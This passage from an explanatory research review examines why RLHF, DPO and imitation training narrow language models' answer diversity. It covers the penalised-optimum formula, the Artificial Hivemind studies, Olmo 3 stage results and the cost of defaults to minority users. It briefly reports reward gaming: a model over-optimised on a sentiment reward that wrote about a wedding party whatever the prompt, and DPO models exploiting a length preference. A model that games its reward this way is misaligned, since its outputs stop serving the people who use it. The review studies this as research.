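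All four accounts predict collapse even with a perfect reward model, so more accurate ratings wouldn't prevent it. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the penalty and the reference model.

| Account | Penalty for drift | Role of the reference model | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Small λ | Secondary | The answer most raters prefer |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mainly λ = 1 | Decisive when very uneven | The reference model's favourite |
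| GX-Chen and colleagues | Any λ | Decides between equal scores | The highest-scoring answer at small λ |
| Sinha and colleagues | None in the theorem | Starting point only | The answer that gets ahead during training |

The first three rows describe the same formula under different conditions, so they don't conflict. The last row describes how training proceeds, which matters most when the penalty is weak or scores are nearly tied.

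### When do a larger λ and early stopping help?

If the reference model is reasonably balanced, a larger λ prevents a narrow majority's preferred answer from becoming almost every answer. With an even reference model and a 60–40 split, the majority's answer stays below 75% as long as λ is above 0.37. But a larger λ also preserves more bad answers. Suppose one of two answers contains a mistake that 20% of raters miss. The best model would give the wrong answer about once in a million times at λ = 0.1, but 2% of the time at λ = 0.37 and 20% at λ = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a toy experiment, where a stronger penalty kept more of the good answers but also more of the poor ones.

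Developers can also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance. In the simplified equation, if a model starts out giving two answers equally often, one pulls ahead at a speed proportional to the gap in their scores. A 95–5 preference moves the odds about seven times as fast as a 60–40 one at first. A shorter training run can therefore remove clearly bad answers before it settles on one of two answers that raters like almost equally.

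But a limit on total drift does little to preserve variety in any one choice, because losing that variety adds little drift. Narrowing three equally common answers to one takes a divergence of ln 3, or about 1.1. A limit of 10 would let a model narrow about 22,000 equally common answers to one, if it used all of its drift that way. Xiao and colleagues add that early stopping can reduce the bias but can't remove it, because the training target is itself biased.

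### Does DPO behave differently?

In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same optimum. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, DPO's loss is lowest when λ times the change in log odds from the reference model equals ln 1.5. At λ = 0.1, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the majority's answer again gets 98.3% of the probability.

This assumes that the data show the 60–40 split. If a pair has only one label, the model would have to collapse completely on that pair to reach the lowest loss. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO overfits the pairs it is given, which makes it sensitive to noise and weak on unfamiliar prompts. A separate reward model can smooth out noisy labels. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) find that existing DPO methods have trouble reaching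 a balance between the reference model and human preferences, which λ is supposed to control.

DPO's loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two answers in a pair. Training can improve the loss while making both answers less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody rated. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO models often exploit a preference for length and have similar problems outside their training data to models trained with a separate reward model. A DPO model can therefore concentrate on a kind of answer that the formula wouldn't predict from the raters' votes.

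## Do trained models answer open prompts too uniformly?

According to the formula for the penalised optimum, a model trained at small λ will give one kind of answer to an open prompt almost every time. To test whether real models do this, researchers need a measure of variety and a baseline, because some similarity is unavoidable. Any two sensible answers to "Write a metaphor about time" share a language, a subject and a rough length, and people also repeat one another.

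### How do researchers measure variety?

The most common measure relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers and gives texts on related subjects similar lists. The similarity between two texts with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on millions of answers, but it combines similarity in subject, wording and ideas into one number.

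Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, checked embedding similarity against human judgement. Three people rated each of 90 pairs of answers to prompts from Infinity-Chat. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches individual sentences. Its correlation with their ratings of similarity in form was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, although people rated it 3 out of 5 for similar meaning and 1 out of 5 for similar form. The researchers had edited some answers to change their form but not their content, which probably lowered the correlation with form.

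A second measure is the effective number of distinct answers. Researchers sort the answers into kinds and compute it from each kind's share $p_i$:

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If a model gives $K$ kinds of answer equally often, the effective number $N$ equals $K$. Rare kinds count for less. A model that gives one kind 80% of the time and twenty others 1% each has an effective number of 3.0, the same as a model that gives three kinds equally often. But someone who asks three times has a 51% chance of getting the same kind every time from the first model and an 11% chance from the second, so the share of the most common kind also matters. Another version of the effective number, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, gives more weight to common kinds and is 1.6 for the first model and 3 for the second.

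Researchers can sort the answers by idea using embeddings, or have a person or a language model label each answer's main idea. Labels are closer to what a reader would notice, but someone has to decide whether "time is a river" and "time is a stream" are one idea or two, and splitting ideas more finely raises the count. The count also depends on the number of answers, since rare ideas turn up only in large samples.

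None of these numbers alone shows that a model is too uniform. An effective number of 3 is the maximum for a question with three good answers, but it is very low for a short story request. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) compares models' answers with the range of valid answers. In the two domains tested, leading models often reduced a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones. This standard is demanding, since a group of people might also leave out many valid answers.

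### The same model before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues compared the same model before and after RLHF, which is the most direct way to study its effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. After RLHF, summaries of the same post used far fewer distinct word sequences and had much more similar embeddings. A third measure, based on whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but only slightly.

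The result may not carry over to chat. In early tests on models trained to follow instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect their measures work best on very short texts, and RLHF models also tend to write longer answers, which distorts the comparison.

In theory, a larger penalty weight should keep more of the reference model's variety. But in one experiment, increasing the weight made summaries of the same post less varied as well as worse. The formula for the optimum therefore doesn't reliably predict what a particular training run will do.

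### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang and colleagues, who collected Infinity-Chat's human ratings, also ran the best-known study of uniformity in chat models. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, with settings that allowed less likely wording. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For comparison, random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

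The study also tested whether the most similar answers come from one model or several. For each prompt, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive answer, they would all have come from one. Jiang and colleagues named the overall pattern the "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that it could make human thought more uniform in the long run.

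Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They used answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and collected 9,000 new answers by asking 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics. The basic measurement held up. A model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer models hadn't become more varied by this measure.

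They object mainly to the baseline. A random pair in the original data could put a blurb for an invented religion beside an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Compared with such a pair, almost any two answers to the same prompt look similar. A fairer comparison is between answers to one prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

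Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and label each answer's main idea. For 50 prompts, they used a clustering algorithm to group the answers by their embeddings and compared answers from different groups.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
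| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (original study) | above 0.8 | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a word-sampling method designed to increase variety. The percentages were at least as high with ordinary sampling.

A similarity above 0.7 therefore shows very little, and one above 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which is hard to explain unless many of them shared an idea. Even if every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, about 43% to 52% of the original pairs would have to share an idea for 61% of them to score that high. This is a rough estimate, because the rows cover somewhat different prompts, models and settings.

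The stricter baseline could also be too strict, because it consists entirely of answers by language models, which may share a style that makes different ideas look alike. When the prompts differ, two answers by one model are hardly more similar than two answers by different models (0.111 against 0.109), so style alone adds almost nothing to the similarity. It could still add something when the subject is the same, and measuring how much would require human answers to the same prompts.

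The count of eight models is just as hard to interpret. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models. Eight is between that and one, the count expected if each model had its own answer. Nobody knows what the count would be if 25 people each wrote 50 answers.

### Rivers, thieves and weavers

Jiang and colleagues' most memorable example was a request for a metaphor involving time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, they saw "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, two dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation between metaphors in the new data. When they ran three clustering methods on the full embeddings, none produced two clusters for any topic, but the number of clusters varied widely between methods, from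 4 to 41 in the main analysis.

Counting the labels gives a clearer answer. Of the 750 new answers about time, 80.5% used a river as a metaphor, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. Other ideas were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of ideas was only 1.86. Of the original 43 models' answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving.

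The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers about time still showed little variety, since no other idea was nearly as common as the river. But time was an unusually uniform topic. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers that the labeller could classify, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

In the 6 October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster "secondary". Even that seems too strong for a group with 3.3% of the answers. They still report a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect" in the revised abstract.

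The long tail affects how developers might reduce uniformity. Jiang and colleagues concluded from min-p's failure that more general solutions must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure isn't evidence against other ways of using a finished model, especially since they found no good evidence that min-p increases variety. If a model already produces rare ideas some of the time, a different prompt might get it to produce them more often. But much of the tail came from five models that answered with lists, so the other ten may have fewer alternatives to offer.

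### Do different models give the same answer?

Models can agree on an idea and still write about it differently. Qiu and colleagues sampled at least 30 answers to each of 279 prompts from 18 models and compared them on 25 measures. They put each measure on a common scale, where 1 means answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are as different as random pairs of answers.

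| What the measure compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.91 |
| Content, matched sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.34 |
| Opening formula | 0.12 |
| Closing formula | 0.10 |

Switching from one model to another makes little difference to the answers, as measured by embedding similarity. A reader would notice more difference, because the wording, length, openings and closings vary a good deal. But content probably matters most to someone looking for a fresh idea, and the answers' similarity is also high when measured sentence by sentence.

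The researchers also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. On the two main measures of content, the distance between different models' answers fell by 10% using whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% using sentence-by-sentence matching. These models differ in size and design as well as age, and most are small, so the trends may not hold for the largest chatbots.

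### Are people more varied?

Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the Hivemind prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that often makes the same comparison may be reproducing what people write.

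Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do include a human baseline, though for a different kind of task. They gave 102 people and 22 language models three creativity tests, which involved listing unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork, writing a chain of 20 words in which each brings the next to mind, and naming ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Such short answers leave little room for differences in writing style. For the main comparison, they used one model from each of seven companies so that closely related models wouldn't exaggerate how similar the models' answers were.

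Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but they were much more similar to one another than people's answers were. Telling the models to be creative increased their variety slightly, but people's answers still varied more. If some participants secretly used a chatbot, that would have made the human answers more alike, so the true gap would be larger than the one measured.

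This is the clearest evidence that models' answers are more uniform than people's, though it has limits. The comparison uses embedding similarity, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and listing uses for a fork is not much like giving advice or explaining something.

### Twenty-seven models and a web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) used a web search as the baseline for factual subjects. They tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Falklands War and K-pop, and sent each model 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". Another language model split the answers into about 70 million claims. The researchers then grouped claims with the same meaning and computed the effective number of distinct claims.

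Comparing equal numbers of answers would be unfair, because a small sample can contain nearly all the claims a repetitive model makes on a topic but miss many of a varied model's rarer ones. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's full range of claims its sample covered, and cut the samples down until all had the same coverage. The search baseline was the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic.

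Every model offered a narrower range of claims than the search results. GPT-5, the most varied model, fell short by at least 18.7%, according to the University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). If the search results contained the equivalent of 100 equally common claims, GPT-5's answers would contain the equivalent of at most about 81. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples often captured a smaller share of their full range of claims than the models' samples did.

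However, between late 2022 and 2025, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones in every model family tested except Qwen. Qiu and colleagues found that models increasingly repeat themselves, but they compared answers to the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues pooled answers to 200 different requests. Both findings can be true, because a newer model could vary its claims more from one request to the next and still answer each request more predictably.

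Larger models gave a narrower range of answers than smaller ones. Letting a model draw on search results widened the range, but more for American topics than for topics from some other countries, where the sources were less varied. On topics tied to a particular country, what the models had memorised matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language one.

The search baseline is hard for a model to match in one respect, because the 40 pages have many authors and the model's answers all come from one source. A person who reads only the top result may see no more variety than a chatbot's user. The measure also doesn't check whether claims are true, so a model that makes many different mistakes would look more varied than an accurate one. This might explain part of the smaller models' lead.

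### Models that vary more than people

Models can also err in the other direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two answers from people do. If people choose answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model chooses it with probability $q_i$, the collision ratio is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

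The model is too uniform if the ratio $R$ is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If people split evenly between two answers and the model splits 90–10, $R$ is 0.82/0.50, or 1.64. The ratio compares only the amount of variety, so if 60% of people choose A and the model gives B 60% of the time, $R$ is 1 even though the model's most common answer is not the one most people choose.

Four small chat models answered questions from two American surveys and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model had to answer as a member of it. Three of the models were too uniform on every survey. Their median ratios of human to model variety were between 1.61 and 2.92, so their answers had only about a third to two thirds of the variety found among real respondents. All three did worst on the World Values Survey, the only one that covers many countries. The fourth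 model, Qwen3.5-2B, came close to the human level of variety.

For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' Python programs with that of human solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models' programs were too uniform, while both Qwen models' programs were more varied than the human ones. Qwen3.5-4B was too uniform on surveys but too varied on code, so uniformity is not a fixed property of a model.

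Some of the extra variety in the models' code may come from errors. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, and there are many more ways to get a program wrong than right.

### What is settled, and what isn't

When people ask the same open question repeatedly, current chatbots often return to one idea, and on creativity tests their answers are more alike than people's. Nobody knows how much more uniform chatbots are on everyday requests, because there is no reliable sample of human answers to compare. The size of the gap also depends on the task, and on some tasks people's answers are more alike than chatbots'.

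Most of this evidence comes from finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made them uniform. Jiang and colleagues name the original training text, memorisation and alignment training as possible sources of the repetition they found, but don't determine which is responsible. Only Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment directly compares how varied a model's summaries are before and after RLHF, and even there the raters' averaged preferences are just one of several things that changed.

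## How much of the narrowing comes from pooled human ratings?

In 2022, a researcher writing as janus blamed RLHF for narrowing OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which hadn't been trained with it. The post, first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" and now *Mysteries of mode collapse*, compared the model with davinci, an older one trained only to predict text. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request often changed which number text-davinci-002 favoured, but the top number usually still got somewhere between 10% and 70% of the probability.

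janus later added a correction, after several credible sources reported that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quoted OpenAI's own description of the method, which OpenAI called FeedME. It was supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and identifies the next version, text-davinci-003, as the one trained with RLHF. janus had discussed the odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

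The correction doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause, because raters chose which outputs the model would imitate. Suppose earlier models gave answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters would score A a 7 while 40% would score B a 7. If only outputs scored 7 were kept, A would make up 60% of them. If a model imitated those outputs and its answers were filtered the same way, A's share would rise to 69%, and after a third round to 77%. According to another commenter, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied their narrowness.

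*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* repeated the test on text-davinci-003, and the preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the base model's choices weren't consistently more evenly spread than those of the two later models. But the test measured only the next word. One commenter objected that a model can vary its wording and still end every story the same way, and found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than its predecessor's. The experiments are too small to settle whether RLHF narrows models more than imitation does, but they show that a model can become very narrow without reinforcement learning.

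### Olmo 3, stage by stage

A better test needs a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, such as Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets, most of which had 500 prompts. Their main measure of semantic diversity is one minus the average embedding similarity between answers to the same prompt.

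The versions come from three training routes. In the Think route, the model first imitated about 2.3 million worked answers by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct route has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million imitation examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

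| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the composition of the data because Think and Instruct use the same methods in the same order, yet their loss of diversity is divided differently between the stages. Nearly all of Think's loss came while it was imitating two teachers. Instruct also lost the most during imitation, but it lost less than Think did in that stage and much more than Think did in DPO.

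The Instruct route supports them further. Its fine-tuning, a second round of imitation, started from Think's fine-tuned model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and regained a median of 40% of that loss. But the new data had more sources, no reasoning traces and some different tasks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

The two routes also finish at almost the same level, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. This is more cautious than their claim in the abstract that "diversity collapse is determined during training by data composition".

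How much diversity each stage removes depends partly on how much the earlier stages left. Think had little left before DPO, so its loss of 4 points doesn't show that DPO is harmless. Even as a share of what remained, though, Think lost less than Instruct, about a tenth compared with more than a third.

Averaging over 15 tasks also hides the results for open-ended prompts. The next table follows the Instruct route on four sets of open-ended prompts and, for comparison, on two sets of news articles to summarise.

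| Prompts | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 53% | 38% | 35% |
| Story ideas (WritingPrompts) | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 35% | 24% | 22% |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 39% | 36% | 35% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 80% | 27% | 26% |
| News summaries (XSum) | 63% | 18% | 18% |

On the open-ended prompts, imitation training had already removed 47% to 65% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed only another 2 to 16 points. The Instruct route's large average loss of diversity during DPO comes mostly from other tasks, such as summaries.

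RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because training changed it so little. On story ideas, it kept almost all of that diversity, but a judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. The finished Think and Instruct models won 97% of their comparisons with the base model. On general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero variants lost between 44% and 51% of their diversity, while the other three lost almost none. The variant trained on general rewards lost the most diversity, and its answers also improved the most. However, its effective number of distinct answers, another measure of variety, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so this loss is uncertain.

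Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers alike. When they made the models answer directly, diversity changed little on most tasks, so they attribute the narrowing to what the models have learned, not to the reasoning format. Summaries were an exception. Without reasoning, the finished model's summaries became roughly twice as diverse, but also much worse.

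### Wrong answers and right ones

Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers and was worth losing. If a base model writes 16 programs and 13 of them fail in different ways, its outputs will look very diverse. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the drop mostly disappears among the correct answers, training has mainly removed errors, but if it is just as large, training has narrowed the model's range of good answers.

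Their figures for the base model and the finished Instruct model give the following shares.

| Test | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, correct answers | Share of the drop found among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a checkable format (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
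| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text gives lower shares for some tests, such as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but the order of the tests is the same. On HumanEval, the base model's variety came mostly from broken programs. On IFEval, the trained model lost many acceptable ways of following the instruction.

One weakness of the comparison is that it includes only problems for which a model gave at least two correct answers, so a base model that rarely succeeds is measured on fewer problems, probably the easier ones. More importantly for open-ended prompts, nobody can apply this split to stories or contested topics, where no check separates right answers from wrong ones. The base model's extra variety on those prompts surely includes some answers that are off topic or incoherent, but the study can't show how many.

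### Where human ratings enter Olmo 3's training

People contributed very little directly to Olmo 3's preference data. For Think's roughly 200,000 pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion, so no human or AI rater had to choose between them. Instruct's data combined pairs made the same way with some that a GPT model had judged. Reinforcement learning relied mostly on automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction-following. About a fifth of Think's prompts at that stage were general chat, and another language model scored the responses.

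Olmo 3 therefore lost almost two thirds of its semantic diversity with hardly any direct averaging of human ratings. Severe narrowing doesn't require such averaging, and a chatbot's similar answers are weak evidence that its raters disagreed.

The study doesn't rule out an effect from pooled ratings. Instruct imitated GPT-4, among other sources, and GPT-4 had been through RLHF, so some of the narrowness Instruct picked up from it may have come from human ratings. Leike's remark about FeedME raises the same possibility. A model whose training relies heavily on human ratings could also lose more variety after the imitation stage than Olmo 3 did. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, RLHF removed a good deal of variety that supervised fine-tuning had left.

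### Four causes and their predictions

The narrowing has four main candidate causes: imitation of a few teachers, typicality bias (raters' preference for familiar wording), averaging of conflicting ratings, and amplification of small leads in score. All four can operate in the same model, but a change in training should affect the narrowing differently depending on which cause is responsible.

| Cause | Change that should restore variety | Change that should make little difference |
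|---|---|---|
| Imitation | More varied answers to imitate | Skipping preference training |
| Typicality bias | Comparing only answers with equally familiar wording | Using a single rater |
| Averaging | A separate model for each group of raters | More raters in the same proportions |
| Amplification | A larger penalty weight λ or a shorter run | More accurate ratings |

Of the possible causes of narrowing, imitation of example answers has the best evidence so far. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories that began "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled eight features of each story, such as location and genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. That comparison doesn't isolate imitation, because the instruction-tuned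 models had also been through preference training. The researchers' own training runs do isolate it, because they used only supervised fine-tuning. In those runs, models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely produced less varied output, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

This doesn't mean that imitation always narrows a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a limit on how far a model's rate of matching answers, $C(q)$, can differ from the rate in the data it imitates, $C(p)$:

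$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

If two people's answers match half the time and the divergence is 0.01, the model's answers must match between 40% and 60% of the time. A model that imitates its data well enough therefore has about as much variety as the data. When the researchers fine-tuned four chat models on enough real survey answers, all four came close to the human level of variety. Springer and colleagues' models presumably narrowed because the answers they imitated had little variety.

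The clearest case of amplification comes from an anecdote that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, told janus. OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised a model against a reward for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. This could happen even if all the raters agreed with each other.

When raters disagree about two answers, averaging their ratings brings the answers' scores closer together, so the model can end up more varied than if the raters had agreed. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and λ is 0.1. The favourite takes essentially all of the outputs if raters split 95–5, but only 60% if they split 51–49. Greater variety on disputed prompts therefore wouldn't show that averaging is harmless. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's answers with what the same ratings would have produced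 if developers hadn't pooled them.

Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B 95% of the time, and the other 40% choose B 95% of the time. Developers could train a separate model on each group's choices and draw answers from the two in proportion to the groups' sizes, or train a single model on all the choices, 59% of which are for A. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, the formula for the penalised optimum gives these shares for A.

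| Model | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the larger group | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Trained on the smaller group | 5% | nearly 0% |
| Mixture of both, 60–40 | 59% | 60% |
| Trained on the pooled choices | 59% | 97% |

At λ = 1, pooling doesn't reduce the overall variety of answers, although each person gets the answer they want less often than they would from their own group's model. At λ = 0.1, pooling almost eliminates B. That loss requires both averaging and amplification, so the share of the narrowing that comes from pooled ratings depends on how strongly developers optimise.

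### The missing experiment

The comparison in the table could be run on a real model, using a fixed set of prompts and answer pairs judged by raters whose groups are known. Researchers would train one model on each group's labels and one on the pooled labels, keeping the starting model, λ, the number of training steps and the number of comparisons the same so that only the labels differed. If the mixture of group models were clearly more varied than the pooled model, the difference would be due to pooling. Any narrowing within the group models would have to come from something else, such as disagreement inside each group.

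Further runs could separate the other causes. Repeating the experiment at several values of λ would measure amplification. Using only pairs with equally familiar wording would show how much typicality bias adds. Starting from a model fine-tuned on varied human answers would show how much imitation adds.

Existing studies compare different groups of raters but don't hold everything else fixed. *MixDPO* (2026) uses PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets with deliberately diverse raters, and treats Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data as a more uniform control. But these datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so a difference in results may not come from the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's behaviour can change with the demographic mix of its raters and the way developers handle disagreement. But behaviour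 can change without becoming more uniform, so a study of narrowing would also have to measure the variety of answers directly.

The main practical obstacle is the shortage of labels. Infinity-Chat has 25 judgements per pair, but for only about 500 pairs, which is very little data for training a reward model. Researchers could use language models to simulate the raters, as Procaccia and colleagues did for descriptions of Paris. They could then easily control how much the raters disagree, but the simulated groups might share the preferences of the model used to simulate them.

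## What does the default answer cost a person whose case is different?

When a prompt gives no clue about who is asking, a strongly optimised model gives almost everyone the same default answer. If that answer doesn't suit someone's case, they lose the difference between what it is worth to them and what the best answer for their case would have been worth. Even the best possible default leaves an average loss of

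$$G=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_y u(y,z)\Big]-\max_y\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[u(y,z)\big]$$

where $u(y,z)$ is the value of answer $y$ to a person with hidden context $z$. In the first term, each person gets the answer that suits them best. In the second, everyone gets the single answer with the highest mean. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use the same gap to measure how much the members of a group disagree.

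In the example with plain, middle and technical answers, where ratings fall in proportion to distance from a person's ideal, each person would rate their own ideal answer 1, but the middle answer averages 0.72. The gap of 0.28 comes entirely from the 70% who wanted an answer at one end, who each rate the middle answer 0.4 below their ideal. If people instead rate every answer except their ideal 0, the best default averages 0.35 and the gap is 0.65.

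Varying the answers doesn't close the gap. Suppose a model gives the three answers 35%, 30% and 35% of the time, matching the share of people who want each one. With distance tastes, the average rating falls from 0.72 to 0.64, because the model often gives a plain answer to someone who wanted a technical one. Brodkey and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which half of the users value only the first of two answers and the other half value only the second. Every mixture of the two is worth 0.5 on average, while a model that can tell the users apart achieves 1.

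Variety helps people who ask again. Someone who wants the plain answer has a 73% chance of seeing it in three tries with the varied model, but under 1% with the model optimised at λ = 0.1, which gives the middle answer 99.5% of the time.

In the photosynthesis example, the loss depends on the default as follows.

| Default explanation | Loss for the 45 (child) | Loss for the 20 (exam) | Loss for the 35 (university) | Average loss |
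|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2.7 |
| School-level | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Biochemical | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |

A single default loses at least 1.3 points on average. A reward model fitted to choices ranks the school-level explanation first, which adds another 0.2 to the average loss. Nobody rejects that explanation, but each person in the university group loses 3 points compared with the answer they could have had.

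### The Pell Grant case

The extra loss can be far larger than 0.2, because choices don't show how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which replies they find helpful, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the replies for most students but badly hurts those who need to know about the grant to see how they could afford college.

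Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of users might have high incomes. Suppose that reading about the grant is a 1-point annoyance to a high-income student and a 10-point benefit to a low-income student.

| What the chatbot does | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always mentions it | −1 | +10 | +1.2 |
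| Mentions it only to low-income students | 0 | +10 | +2.0 |

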